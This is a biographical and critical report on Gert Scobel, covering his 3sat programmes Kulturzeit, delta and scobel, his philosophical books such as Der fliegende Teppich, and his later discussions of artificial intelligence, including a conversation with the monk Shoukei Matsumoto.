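# Gert Scobel: philosopher, science journalist and 3sat presenter

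## Studies and television career, from Kulturzeit to scobel

Gert Scobel is a German journalist, television presenter and author who trained in philosophy and theology. He was born in Aachen on 12 May 1959, according to the Brockhaus encyclopedia entry *Gert Scobel*. German viewers know him mainly from 3sat, a public channel for culture and science, where he worked for thirty years. He began there as a presenter of the daily culture programme *Kulturzeit* and ended as the head of the Thursday discussion programme *scobel*.

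Scobel worked for both of Germany's national public broadcasting organisations, ARD and ZDF. ARD is a federation of regional stations, including Hessischer Rundfunk (HR) in Hesse and Westdeutscher Rundfunk (WDR) in North Rhine-Westphalia. ZDF is a single national broadcaster based in Mainz. They run 3sat with the public broadcasters of Austria (ORF) and Switzerland (SRG), and ZDF coordinates the channel. Because all four partners contribute programmes, Scobel was able to appear on 3sat for ARD in some years and for ZDF in others.

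### Studies and first jobs

From 1977, Scobel studied philosophy and Catholic theology at Sankt Georgen, the Jesuit college in Frankfurt am Main, and for part of that time in Berkeley, California. The German National Academic Foundation, which supports gifted students, accepted him during these years.

Scobel's biographies disagree about which institution he attended in Berkeley. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Gert Scobel*, a speaker profile, names the University of California. Berlin Science Week's *Gert Scobel*, a profile for the 2025 festival, names the Graduate Theological Union, an association of theological schools near the university's campus. The Graduate Theological Union is more likely, because Scobel was a theology student and the University of California, a state university, has no theological faculty. The two institutions open courses to each other's students, which may be how the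 more famous name entered his biographies. Some doubt remains because Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg's *Prof. Gert Scobel*, the curriculum vitae on the website of the university where he now teaches, names only the town.

After his studies he taught briefly at the University of San Francisco as part of an intercultural research project. He then worked in radio and for the magazine of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a major German daily. According to a University of Duisburg-Essen press release (Becker 2018, *UDE*), the radio work was at HR, the station where he trained from 1988 to 1989. His traineeship, a *Volontariat*, was the usual way into German journalism. It covered radio and television and specialised in culture and science, which remained his fields. He later wrote and directed documentaries and features as a freelancer for ARD, HR and WDR, including some on brain research and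 artificial intelligence.

### Kulturzeit, nano and delta

3sat launched Kulturzeit in 1995 with Scobel as one of its first presenters. The programme aired every weekday, and he anchored it on behalf of ARD.

Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg says Scobel presented Kulturzeit until 2014, but ZDF says in a 2018 brochure on its science programmes that he left at the end of 2007. Brockhaus and Frankfurter Buchmesse also give 2007. This report uses 2007 because ZDF coordinates 3sat and was broadcasting his programme when it published the brochure. The 2014 date may come from confusion with a Sunday programme he presented on ZDF until that year.

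Scobel's work on Kulturzeit won him his first prizes, the German Television Award for best information programme in 1999 and the Bavarian Television Award in 2001. Some biographies date the German award to 1998, when the broadcasters set it up, but the first ceremony was held a year later. Biographies also sometimes credit the Bavarian award to Kulturzeit and delta together, although Scobel did not start on delta until 2004.

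In the same period he helped found nano, 3sat's daily science magazine, which first aired on 1 December 1999. The four partners of 3sat make it in a shared newsroom in Mainz. It runs for thirty minutes each weekday and covers technology, research, nature and the humanities. In 2018 ZDF described it as the only science magazine on German-language television that kept up with the day's news.

Scobel did a good deal of other presenting while he was still at Kulturzeit. From July 2001 to July 2003 he anchored the *Morgenmagazin*, ARD's breakfast programme, which reached a far more general audience than 3sat. In 2003 he moved to "sonntags – TV fürs Leben" ("Sundays: TV for Life") on ZDF, which he presented until 2014. He also presented the book programmes "Leselust" on WDR, "Bücher Bücher" on HR and, later, "Buchzeit" on 3sat. For KiKA, the children's channel of ARD and ZDF, he co-founded and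 presented three seasons of "Nächster Halt" ("Next Stop"), a philosophy and science series for children and teenagers. He and the documentary maker Lutz Hachmeister made a ZDF film about the literary critic Marcel Reich-Ranicki, and they were nominated for the German Television Award for it in 2007.

The direct forerunner of scobel was delta, which ZDF calls a weekly interdisciplinary *Denk-Magazin*, roughly a "magazine for thinking". Scobel ran its editorial team and presented it for ZDF on 3sat from 2004 to early 2008. In 2005 he won a Grimme Prize, one of Germany's leading television awards, in the "special" category, for editing and presenting delta and for presenting Kulturzeit.

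The trade journal *Medium Magazin* also named him Culture Journalist of the Year. Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg dates the award to 2005, while other biographies give 2006. The journal chooses winners at the end of the year and presents the prizes early the next, so both dates could refer to the same award. The 2005 date is better supported, but the discrepancy is unresolved.

### How the programme scobel worked

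In April 2008 the programme scobel replaced delta. Scobel kept both of his roles, which Becker gives as head of the editorial team and presenter.

The programme had a fixed place in the schedule, Thursdays at 21:00, and ran for 60 minutes. From 2012 3sat gave the whole of Thursday evening to science. A 45-minute documentary came first, at 20:15, and Scobel then took up its subject with guests from several disciplines. In the autumn of 2018 the pairs looked like this:

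| Thursday | Documentary at 20:15 | scobel at 21:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Poverty as a test laboratory | New paths in development policy |
| 27 September | Parents who are violent towards their children | Psychological violence |
| 4 October | Growing old in care | The care agenda |
| 18 October | The quality of teachers | What is wrong with schools |
| 25 October | The mystery of anaesthesia | The art of decision |
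| 8 November | The new enthusiasm for shooting | World peace as an illusion |
| 15 November | Clean air as a human right | Suffocating cities |
| 13 December | Drought in Germany | New climate targets |

The connection was sometimes loose. Anaesthesia and decision-making, for example, have little in common beyond the brain, and that edition came from a neuroscience forum in Frankfurt. On two other Thursdays in the same schedule, 3sat showed "wissen aktuell", an ARD series that took over the evening four to six times a year. By then ZDF counted more than 250 editions of scobel. That is about one a fortnight over ten and a half years, so the usual description of the programme as "weekly" is more accurate for its time slot than for the number of editions.

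The programme's editorial team originally belonged to a separate ZDF directorate for satellite channels. ZDF dissolved that directorate on 1 April 2017 and moved the team into its department for history and science, alongside the makers of the popular documentary series "Terra X".

The edition "Was kann ich wissen?" ("What can I know?") is a good example of how Scobel mixed disciplines. The title is one of Immanuel Kant's basic questions of philosophy, and according to Leibniz-HBI's *What Do I Need to Know?* three guests discussed it with him:

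- Wiebke Loosen, who researches journalism at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg and studies how a public forms under digital conditions.
- Maren Urner, a neuroscientist and professor of sustainable transformation in Münster, who works on how people process information and on the effects of mainly negative news.
- Marcus Willaschek, a philosopher in Frankfurt and a specialist on Kant, who shares responsibility for the standard scholarly edition of Kant's writings.

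The edition started from the idea that people, including scientists and journalists, only ever have approximations of reality, some more successful than others. Scientists should therefore state their uncertainties, and journalists should disclose the perspective from which they report. But both professions are losing control over what reaches the public. Anyone can now reach an audience through TikTok or Telegram without an editor checking the material, and researchers increasingly publish outside scientific journals, avoiding the usual peer review. Scobel asked his guests whether journalism will disappear, and whether science is losing its credibility and with it its value to society.

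The announcement for the edition also included a stronger claim, unnecessary to the argument, that no absolute truth applies equally to everyone. If all knowledge is approximate, anyone may be mistaken, but it does not follow that the truth differs from person to person, because an approximation can be better or worse only if there is something for it to approximate.

ZDF's 2018 brochure printed a conversation between Scobel and Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin and one of the guests in the edition of 25 October. Scobel began by asking how people can make good decisions in a world too complex for anyone to survey. Hertwig replied that simple rules of thumb often perform very well, and occasionally better than elaborate statistical models. Such models need large amounts of stable data, which are often missing in a changing world. He gave the financial markets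 as an example.

Scobel asked whether scientists should still recommend the complex models, since they are the most accurate tools available. Hertwig replied that this was true only under some conditions, because a forecast often improves when it leaves out uncertain or irrelevant information. Scobel then turned to politics, calling populists such as Donald Trump masters of simplification, and asked where sensible simplifying stops. Hertwig admitted that this was hard to answer. He said people can manipulate others by making things needlessly complicated as well as too simple, and that knowing what to leave out takes experience, both one's own and other people's.

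Scobel and Hertwig ended by discussing civic education. Hertwig contrasted "nudging", which steers people towards a choice by arranging their surroundings, with "boosting", which makes them more competent to choose for themselves. In the case of organ donation, he explained, a government can nudge by registering every citizen as a potential donor unless they object, or boost by asking citizens to decide and giving them clear information. Throughout the exchange, Scobel granted points and then looked for cases in which they might fail, much as the leader of a university seminar would.

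In 2018 the programme earned him a second honour connected with the Grimme Prize. The German Adult Education Association (DVV), which founded the prize, gave its own "special honour" that year to Scobel, Inge von Bönninghausen and Armin Wolf. *Grimme-Preis*, a notice in the adult education journal *weiter bilden*, reports that the jury praised how he connected science with its presentation in the media. In a statement quoted by ZDF, the jury also argued that his kind of science journalism matters more at a time when "felt truths" are displacing facts in public argument.

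This honour was awarded in 2018, not in 2017 as Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg states. The official prize publication of the Grimme-Institut (2018) has a separate entry for it, and a press kit from the Grimme-Institut (2018) dates the ceremony in Marl to 13 April 2018. The mistake probably arose because the publication reviews the television year 2017. Biographies list two further prizes from scientific societies: the German Psychological Society's prize for science journalism in 2018 and the Lorenz Oken Medal of the Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians in 2019.

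### The YouTube channel and the departure from 3sat

In September 2020 3sat started a YouTube channel, also called scobel. Instead of leading a discussion among experts, as he did on television, he mostly talked to the camera himself, once a week, about a philosophical question often prompted by current events. Grimme-Institut's *Grimme Online Award 2022* (2022) mentions conscious robots, climate protection, art and the nature of the self among the subjects. The channel also featured conversations with guests, and its graphics were sparse. By 2022 it had more than 100,000 subscribers.

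Scobel wrote and hosted the videos. ZDF and 3sat published them with their own editorial staff and outside help from Objektiv Media, the company of Mirko Drotschmann, whose history videos are popular in Germany. In 2022, the nominating commission of the Grimme Online Award, the online journalism counterpart of the Grimme Prize, put scobel on a list of 27 candidates, in the category "Knowledge and Education". According to Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, the channel won the audience prize. phil.COLOGNE's *About Gert Scobel*, a profile from the Cologne philosophy festival he co-founded, mentions a Grimme Online Award without specifying which one.

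Scobel's work on the 3sat channel ended in 2024, according to phil.COLOGNE, a year before the television programme did. The programme kept its format into its last season. FAU's *Aida Bosch bei Scobel (Wissenschaftstalk auf 3sat)* (2025), a notice from the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, announces Bosch as a guest on 6 March 2025 for an edition on rites and rituals, in the usual Thursday slot at 21:00. The last edition aired on 12 June 2025, and Scobel retired from 3sat at 66.

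His successors took over in September 2025 under a new title, NANO Talk. *Alena Buyx Joins 3sat’s NANO Talk as New Co-Host* (2025), a notice from the Munich machine-learning research centre MCML, names the medical ethicist Buyx and the journalist Stephanie Rohde as alternating hosts. Rohde comes from radio, and lit.COLOGNE's *About Stephanie Rohde* lists a morning news programme, a philosophy programme and a daily podcast among her work for the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk.

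Much of the old arrangement survives, although the evening is now named after nano, the magazine Scobel helped to found, instead of after him. 3sat's *NANO Doku* (2026), the programme page for the documentaries, lists a 43-minute film on a Thursday at 20:15 in September 2026 and recommends a 58-minute NANO Talk in which Buyx discusses muscles with her guests.

Scobel meanwhile continued online without 3sat, on an independent channel again called scobel. It publishes a new episode every Thursday at 19:00, on YouTube and as a podcast. The episode notes on Audible name the television company probono Fernsehproduktion as the producer, and the company's credits for the channel include the journalist Friedrich Küppersbusch. Scobel presents, researches and writes the episodes. Claus Ast, who designed the look of the 3sat videos, now makes the drawings for the new ones.

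Episodes from January 2026 cover philosophy, science and current politics, as the television programme did. One of 25 minutes deals with the Münchhausen trilemma, the argument that nobody can ever fully justify a claim because each reason needs another, and the chain of reasons either never ends, goes in a circle or stops at an arbitrary point. Scobel asks why people can nevertheless rely on what they know. Another, of 26 minutes, covers fraud in science and the "paper mills" that sell fabricated studies, and its notes list the research literature behind it. In an hour-long interview, Scobel talks to Rieke Havertz, a correspondent on the United States, about Donald Trump's foreign policy and what it means for Europe.

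Licence fees from German households paid for the 3sat videos, while three non-profit organisations pay for the new ones: the Udo Keller Stiftung Forum Humanum, the marine foundation Okeanos, and the AVE Institut, which promotes mindfulness and social engagement. The notes to each episode disclose all three. The Udo Keller Stiftung also helps to fund the phil.COLOGNE festival.

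## Books, professorship and public philosophy

Scobel wrote his main philosophical books for general readers between 2008 and 2021, while he was running the television programme. In them he often returns to a question he also put to his studio guests, which is how people can think and act well in a world too complex for anyone to grasp as a whole.

### Wisdom, faith and thinking

The first of these books was *Weisheit: Über das, was uns fehlt* ("Wisdom: On What We Lack", 2008). Wisdom remained one of his main subjects. In an interview for evolve's *Eine achtsame Zukunft* (2022), a magazine supplement for a conference on meditation and science, he defined it as a sustainable way of dealing with complex, existentially important problems. By "complex" he means that many factors act on one another, so nobody can fully foresee a decision's side effects. His examples are a separated couple, two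 companies in conflict and two states heading for war. Problems that mathematics or natural science can solve do not require wisdom, however difficult they are.

The definition combines two traditions. In the Western one, which goes back to Socrates, a wise person knows the limits of their own knowledge. In the Buddhist one, wisdom is part of a practice and has two sides: *prajna*, the insight that nothing exists by itself, and *karuna*, active care for all beings. Scobel, who practises Zen, avoids translating karuna as "compassion" because he does not think it is mainly a feeling. He also does not think that spiritual insight protects anyone from error. He points to Zen's involvement in Japanese nationalism, and says that people who have had such insights must still admit and correct their mistakes. Scobel also contributed to *Weisheit*, in which Hampe and Marchal brought together theoretical,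 poetic and meditative approaches to wisdom.

In 2010 he turned to religion in *Der Ausweg aus dem Fliegenglas* ("The Way Out of the Fly Bottle"), subtitled "How We Can Reconcile Faith and Reason". The title comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that his aim in philosophy was to show the fly the way out of the fly bottle. Scobel first describes the limits that human biology, logic and the complexity of the world place on reason. He then argues that reason depends on *Glauben*, a German word that covers both everyday belief and religious faith. Doubt comes after belief, he argues, because a person who believed nothing would have no basis for doubt. This argument supports belief in the everyday sense, but it does not show that anyone needs religious faith, which Scobel discusses in a separate chapter.

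Scobel holds that God's existence can be neither proved nor disproved. He discusses a parable made famous by the philosopher Antony Flew, in which a man insists that a gardener tends a clearing in the jungle. When nobody ever sees the gardener, the man says he is invisible, and later that he cannot be touched or heard either. In the end, his claim hardly differs from saying that there is no gardener. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications", and Scobel suggests that God may survive it. The book, *Der Ausweg aus dem Fliegenglas* (2010), seems to have sold quickly, since a library's copy is a third edition from the same year.

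In *Warum wir philosophieren müssen* ("Why We Have to Philosophise", 2012), Scobel set out to explain what the experience of thinking consists of, what philosophy is and why people need it. He usually writes the German noun for thinking with a small letter, against the rules of spelling, because he regards thinking as an activity, not a thing. He argues that thinking is also a bodily experience and that reason does not exist outside human bodies, so nobody can look up what is rational as they would look up a law in a book.

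In the opening chapter of *Warum wir philosophieren müssen* (2012), Scobel offers a simple test for philosophical questions. He asks readers to list all the questions they have in life and cross out those that facts, an encyclopedia or an internet search will eventually answer. The remaining questions, such as what beauty is, are the philosophical ones. The test is broad enough to include "Should I change jobs?", but Scobel accepts that such questions are often very personal. Booksellers promoted the book with the promise that philosophy makes people happier, but in the opening chapter Scobel only asks whether it does.

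Scobel says he came to philosophy at about 14, when his father gave him a popular history of the subject by Hans Joachim Störig, which starts with India and China and reaches the Greeks only after a hundred pages. He soon used what he learned about Kant from the book to contradict his religion teacher. The early contact with Asian thought may help explain why Buddhist and Chinese ideas appear so often in his later work.

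### The flying carpet

In *Der fliegende Teppich* ("The Flying Carpet", 2017), Scobel claims that the world has no floor, and that what looks like a floor is more like a flying carpet. This is his best-known image. He had used a version of it five years earlier, when he wrote that science and poetry are knotting the same carpet.

He illustrates this with a photograph of the British fashion designer Paul Smith as a boy, apparently flying on a carpet. Smith's father, an amateur photographer, had laid the living-room carpet over crates in the garden and made a photomontage. Scobel comments that the things in the picture exist, but not in that way, and that the skill that produced the illusion is invisible. He thinks that in modern life, knowledge and technology similarly carry people so reliably that they feel solid ground beneath them, until an accident or other misfortune shows that there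 was none. In a statement the publisher printed with *Der fliegende Teppich* (2017), he adds that only fictions, imagination and inventions keep people from falling.

The philosophical argument behind the image is the Münchhausen trilemma. Hans Albert, a German philosopher, named it after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Scobel explains it in scobel's *Alles nur Fiktion?* (2026) ("Is It All Just Fiction?"), an episode of his online channel. A thermometer shows how it works. Suppose someone says that the water in a pan is at 100 degrees, and gives the thermometer as the reason. Why trust the thermometer? There are three ways to go on:

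- The speaker can say that the maker checked it against a better instrument. That instrument needs checking too, and so does the next one, so the reasons never end.
- The speaker can say that it always shows 100 degrees in boiling water. But this assumes that boiling water is at 100 degrees, so the reasoning goes in a circle.
- The speaker can simply declare that this thermometer is accurate. The questions then stop, but at an arbitrary point.

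Any other claim leads to the same choice. Scobel thinks people can still rely on what they know, because knowledge holds together like a carpet, in which no single thread carries the whole and the crossing threads hold each other in place.

He supports the comparison with two older ones. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever docking. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. Plato described the art of government as a kind of weaving that joins everything in the state together. The episode notes attribute this passage to the *Politeia* (*Republic*), but it comes from the *Statesman*.

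The trilemma supports only part of what Scobel concludes from it. It shows that nobody can prove a claim beyond all further questions, but the world could still have a floor, a solid reality that people know only imperfectly. Albert concluded more modestly that people should give up the search for certainty and keep testing their beliefs. Scobel seems to have moved a little in this direction. In 2017 he called the absence of a floor "completely real", but in the 2026 episode he explains why the world is not bottomless even though it has no floor.

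The comparison with weaving also faces the standard objection that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. A good novel is internally consistent, and so are many conspiracy theories. Two consistent accounts can even contradict each other, in which case at least one must be wrong. Moritz Schlick, who belonged to the same circle of Viennese philosophers as Neurath, made this objection in 1934, arguing that if coherence were the only test of truth, a fairy tale could be as true as a history book. Scobel's own photograph illustrates the problem. The boy, the carpet and the sky fit together well, but the boy was actually sitting on crates that stood on the ground.

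Scobel needs an answer to Schlick's objection because he does not regard all fictions as equally good. In the last part of the book, he treats nationalism as a way of living in a fiction and calls the belief that life is simple false. He does not reply to the objection directly, but a reply can be built from his work. In the foreword, a carpet can suddenly stop carrying the people on it. In his later book with Markus Gabriel, he insists that science, ethics and politics all deal with the same reality. On this view, a set of beliefs must be coherent and also keep working when people act on it, and a bad set will eventually fail them. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the beliefs depend on something outside them, which many philosophers would call a foundation.

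### Mindfulness and the radical middle

Scobel's next book, *NichtDenken* (2018), is about mindfulness and how it can change body, mind and society. phil.COLOGNE translates the title as "Don't Think", although "Not-Thinking" is closer to the German noun. The epilogue of his 2012 book had already discussed the experience of not-thinking. In the interview with evolve, he says that concepts always divide the world into opposites, and that this division can fall away in the Buddhist experience of emptiness. Thinking does not stop, he says, and a scientist must still make distinctions.

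He also believes that training one's own awareness is a decisive step towards a better democratic culture. He offers little evidence for this, and his own example of Zen and Japanese nationalism shows that such training does not automatically improve democratic culture.

His main work on ethics is *Zwischen Gut und Böse* ("Between Good and Evil", 2021), which he wrote with Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn. It consists of conversations recorded between October 2020 and January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In it, they reject the idea that ethics could ever be a finished system of principles, arguing that reality is always more complex than people expect.

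Scobel says he used to believe in a round table of reason, where people who laid out all the facts and arguments would eventually agree. His experience of public debate, especially during the pandemic, changed his mind. In a debate about nuclear power as an answer to climate change, he says, well-informed opponents need about ten minutes to present all the disputed arguments. To settle the matter, they would then need a higher standpoint from which to weigh them, but none exists. The problem resembles the trilemma, since any rule for weighing arguments would need its own justification.

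Gabriel criticises what he calls "Platonism in ethics", the belief that there must be an exact number to guide moral decisions. Scobel mentions Germany's pandemic threshold of 50 new infections per 100,000 people in a week, and how 51 suddenly made everyone very nervous. Their criticism is fair if people mistake such a number for a moral truth. But a government that has to act quickly still needs to set a threshold, and publishing it at least treats every district alike.

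The two propose a "radical middle" in place of fixed principles. In the interview with evolve, Scobel describes it as a procedure. The people in a conflict first clear a space between their positions, then listen to each other as openly as they can, and make a moral judgement only afterwards. Listening is necessary because nobody can see what they do not know, and only other people can point it out. The procedure takes time, so it does not suit a catastrophe, when people have to act at once even if they may be wrong.

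Scobel distinguishes the middle from an average or a compromise, and says that averages can be deadly. He again uses climate policy as his example. He argues that politicians spent years looking for a consensus that would hurt nobody, and so did nothing, when they should have made a radical ecological change twenty years earlier.

This example also shows a weakness in the theory. Scobel is sure that one of the extremes was right, but listening to all sides would not by itself have told him which one. He must also have relied on evidence about the climate and on some principle about what people owe to later generations. He also says that he might act differently tomorrow in the same situation, which looks arbitrary if nothing relevant has changed. The radical middle is therefore more convincing as advice on how to prepare a decision than as a replacement for moral principles.

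Scobel published another book in 2021, under the English title *Complexify your life*.

### Teaching and the philosophy festival

Scobel has been a professor at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences since 2016, according to Frankfurter Buchmesse. He was a guest lecturer in technology journalism there in 2012 and 2013. The university calls him "Adjunct Professor for interdisciplinarity and philosophy" on its English website. The German title is most likely *Honorarprofessor*, which universities give to people who teach alongside a main career elsewhere. This title does not come with a salaried chair, although biographies that simply call him a professor can give that impression.

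His work at the university covers the philosophy and history of science, ethics and the media. He belongs to the directorate of its Centre for Ethics and Responsibility (ZEV), which the university founded in spring 2018, two years after his appointment. The centre examines the responsibilities of scientists and students, above all in technical subjects. This includes research ethics in the narrow sense, but the main focus is their wider responsibility towards society, nature, industry and politics. Scobel's own projects there deal with life in complex surroundings, wisdom and meditation, and the ethics of algorithms.

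He also taught political science as a lecturer at the NRW School of Governance in Duisburg in 2008, 2011 and 2014. His subjects were politics as a complex system, strategic communication and party democracy, and internet policy and surveillance. In the winter semester of 2018/19 he returned as the Mercator Foundation's visiting professor for policy management.

Scobel helped to found phil.COLOGNE, an international philosophy festival held in Cologne every year since 2013, and has been on its programme team from the start. He also writes columns for the magazines *Philosophie Magazin* and *moment by moment*.

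## How he came to cover artificial intelligence

Scobel came to artificial intelligence (AI) through an earlier interest in the brain. The films he made as a freelancer after 1989 dealt with both subjects, but Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg gives no titles or dates for them, so the year of his first film on AI is unknown.

In those years, many AI programs followed rules that human experts had written down. Artificial neural networks, which learn from examples and loosely imitate nerve cells, were only just becoming popular again. Brain researchers and AI researchers borrowed a lot from each other, so it made sense for a journalist to follow both.

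### Laboratories, Günne and the ethics of algorithms

Scobel received two fellowships from EICOS, the European Initiative for Communicators of Science, which placed science journalists in research laboratories. In 1997, while presenting Kulturzeit, he went to the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology in Martinsried, near Munich (Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg calls it the Institute for Neuroscience). In 2006, by then in charge of delta, he went to the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry in Göttingen and the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel. The two German institutes did biological research, so the fellowships are better evidence of his interest in the brain than of any training in AI.

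He worked directly with an AI researcher in 2013, when he co-chaired IK2013, a spring school in Günne, North Rhine-Westphalia. It was part of an annual series for people in AI, neuroscience and cognitive science. His co-chairs were Thomas Christaller, a director of the applied research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, and Bettina Bläsing of Bielefeld University.

The meeting's theme was "Wicked Problems, Complexity and Wisdom". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made the term "wicked problem" known in 1973, using it for problems such as urban poverty, which people cannot define without favouring some solution. Nobody can say when such a problem is finally solved, and every attempt changes the situation, so nobody can start again from the same point. Chess, long a favourite test for AI researchers, is the opposite, because both players know what counts as winning and a program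 can lose a million practice games without harming anyone. The theme suited Scobel's interest in wisdom, but a meeting's title is weak evidence of what he thought about AI at the time.

His later project at the university, "Ethics of algorithms", concerns AI more directly. It is part of his work at the ZEV, the university's ethics centre, so it probably began after the centre opened in spring 2018. In it, he examines what an ethical foundation for AI, information and the information society would look like. In his university profile, Scobel writes that he is particularly interested in the complexity of life and the use of "self-learning" algorithms and "artificial intelligence". He does not explain why he puts both terms in quotation marks. He may doubt that such systems really learn or are intelligent, or he may simply be marking technical terms.

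"Foundation" is a surprising word from Scobel, who argues in his books that the world has no foundation and that ethics can never be a finished system of principles. He may mean it loosely, as a starting point that people can revise. The difference matters because engineers need fairly definite instructions before they can build a system, and his "radical middle", in which people listen to each other before they judge, does not easily produce any. The profile raises the question but does not answer it.

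### Programmes on AI in medicine and science

Scobel devoted an edition of his Thursday series on 3sat to AI in medicine, under the title "Healthy through AI". It aired no later than June 2025, when the series ended. The guests included Britta Böckmann, a computer scientist in Dortmund who works on telemedicine and software that supports medical decisions. According to Dortmund University of Applied Sciences and Arts, the edition covered more precise diagnoses, treatment tailored to each patient and more efficient care, but also ethical problems, data protection and the future role of doctors.

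The role of doctors is perhaps the hardest of these subjects. A doctor may be wrong to overrule a program or to follow it, and either way the patient will want to know who is responsible. Dortmund's summary describes the discussion as a whole, so it does not show whether Scobel was more hopeful or more worried. His 3sat videos also covered AI, and by 2022 their subjects included conscious robots.

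AI also came up on his independent channel in the episode of 8 January 2026, which was about fraud in science. According to the episode notes, AI-generated research is among the threats to science, and the present career system encourages fraud. The reading list includes a 2024 book by Bernhard Sabel on AI, greed and fraud in research. If the career system is the main cause, AI makes an old kind of fraud easier, and banning AI tools would not remove the motive for it.

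### The conversation with Shoukei Matsumoto

Scobel took up the philosophical side of AI in a 2025 episode on the same channel, "Künstliche Intelligenz: Spiegel oder Abgrund unserer Menschlichkeit?" ("Artificial Intelligence: Mirror or Abyss of Our Humanity?"). The episode grew out of a conversation with the Japanese Buddhist monk Shoukei Matsumoto.

Matsumoto belongs to Jōdo Shinshū, a school of Pure Land Buddhism that relies more on trust in the Buddha Amida than on the meditation that Scobel practises in Zen. He studied philosophy in Tokyo and business in India, and runs a company called Interbeing. The University of Bonn's profile *Shoukei Matsumoto* lists him as a visiting professor for "AI in the Human Context" from May to July 2025. He worked there with Markus Gabriel on the ethics of AI, according to House of Beautiful Business' interview *Work Like a Monk*. In the interview, he also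 discusses AI as a "functional Buddha". Gabriel, who wrote *Zwischen Gut und Böse* with Scobel, may have brought Matsumoto and Scobel together.

According to the episode's description, humans have subjectivity, while AI only calculates probabilities. The description also calls AI a contrast agent that makes human nature visible, rather than a god or an enemy. Doctors give patients a contrast agent before a scan so that blood vessels or organs stand out from the surrounding tissue. On this view, people can learn about themselves by noticing how they differ from AI. The mirror in the episode's title suggests the reverse, since people look in a mirror to see what they look like. Both images are partly right, because chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and their answers show human habits as well as differences from humans.

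Matsumoto gives an example of such a contrast in an essay for *Living Dharma*, probably "Human Literacy in the Age of AI". He asked ChatGPT what time was to it. The chatbot answered that time did not exist for it and was only a timestamp attached to a dataset. This reminded Matsumoto of the Buddhist teaching that form is emptiness and emptiness is form, and made him notice that he had always taken the existence of time for granted. Belshaw quotes long passages from the essay in the blog post *We humans are limited to having only one perspective at a time*.

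The answer is poor evidence about ChatGPT, because a chatbot can produce a fluent sentence about itself whether or not it is true. But Matsumoto could still learn something about his own assumptions from the exchange, much as readers can from a character in a novel. AI can work as a contrast agent in this way even if nobody knows what it is.

The claim about subjectivity needs more support. Having subjectivity means having experiences, so that it feels like something to be in pain or to see red. "Calculates probabilities" is a fair short description of how a chatbot writes. It breaks a text into small pieces and calculates how likely each possible next piece is. For example, after "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets a very high probability. The chatbot picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

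This explains how the system produces the answer, but it does not settle whether the system experiences anything. A neuroscientist could likewise explain a person's speech as electrical and chemical signals passing between nerve cells, without mentioning experience, even though the person has experiences.

In the essay passages that Belshaw quotes, Matsumoto argues that the human brain, like AI, processes information probabilistically. Neuroscientists disagree about how far that is true. But if it is, calculating probabilities cannot rule out subjectivity, because humans would then have none either.

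The argument therefore also needs the premise that experience requires something humans have and AI lacks. Matsumoto suggests that this is the body. He writes that humans have bodies and AI does not, so a human always speaks as "someone, somewhere", while AI appears as no one, from nowhere.

This premise is incomplete as a claim about experience. A body gives its owner a viewpoint, but a mounting gives a security camera one too, and hardly anyone thinks the camera has experiences. An engineer could also put a chatbot's software into a robot with eyes and hands. Matsumoto also mentions life, which is a stronger condition because a robot does not have to keep itself alive as an animal does. He would still have to explain why only living things can have experiences.

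The American philosopher John Searle defended a different premise. He held that consciousness depends on the physical powers of the brain, so a computer that merely simulates a brain is no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet. Functionalists disagree, because they think the right organisation is enough for a mind, whatever it is made of. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so the fact that AI calculates probabilities is not enough to show that it lacks subjectivity. AI may well lack subjectivity, as the description concludes.

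Scobel's description gives no further premise. The closest one in his own work is the argument in *Warum wir philosophieren müssen* that thinking is a bodily experience. But that argument is about thinking, and the book was published thirteen years before the episode, so using it to complete the description would be guessing at Scobel's view.

The essay also argues that AI can help people know themselves. Matsumoto thinks people can hold only one perspective at a time and need dialogue to adjust it. He writes that they rarely take up another person's point of view, and that AI can help because it offers an astonishing range of perspectives to anyone willing to ask and listen. In 2022 Scobel gave this role to other people, arguing that nobody can see what they do not know. A chatbot can point out an argument its user has missed, but unlike the other side in most real conflicts, it has no stake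 in the outcome.

Matsumoto connects his relaxed attitude to AI with Japan. He says Japanese culture sees humans as one part of a web of relationships that includes animals, mountains and rivers, and welcomes AI into it. He also thinks that centuries of earthquakes and tsunamis have taught people in Japan to accept what they cannot prevent. Such generalisations about a whole country are hard to test, and the comparison with disasters is awkward because companies and governments decide which AI systems to build and use.

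### Gabriel, the festival and the question of risk

Scobel returned to AI in an interview with Gabriel, published on *scobel* no later than March 2026. The two discussed current debates about the American company Anthropic and its AI model Claude. They also talked about automation, the ethics of AI and whether Europe has to find its own way in the age of AI. The episode's notes do not give Scobel's answer to the question about Europe.

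On 12 June 2026 he hosted a "Long Night of Artificial Intelligence" at phil.COLOGNE, the festival he co-founded. Most of the guests had written books on the subject, and phil.COLOGNE's *The long night of artificial intelligence* describes what each of them brought to the evening:

- Markus Gabriel, the author of *Ethische Intelligenz* ("Ethical Intelligence"), asked about morality.
- Roberto Simanowski, a media philosopher, dealt with what happens to meaning when algorithms do the writing.
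- Sibylle Anderl, a science journalist, distrusts the comfort that progress brings.
- Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician, examined the political consequences. His book links AI to a new fascism.
- Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst, spoke about geopolitics.

The festival also lists Fabiola Gerpott, a professor who has co-written a book about work. Mühlhoff (2026) does not name her among the other speakers in *At phil.COLOGNE 2026*, so it is unclear whether she took part.

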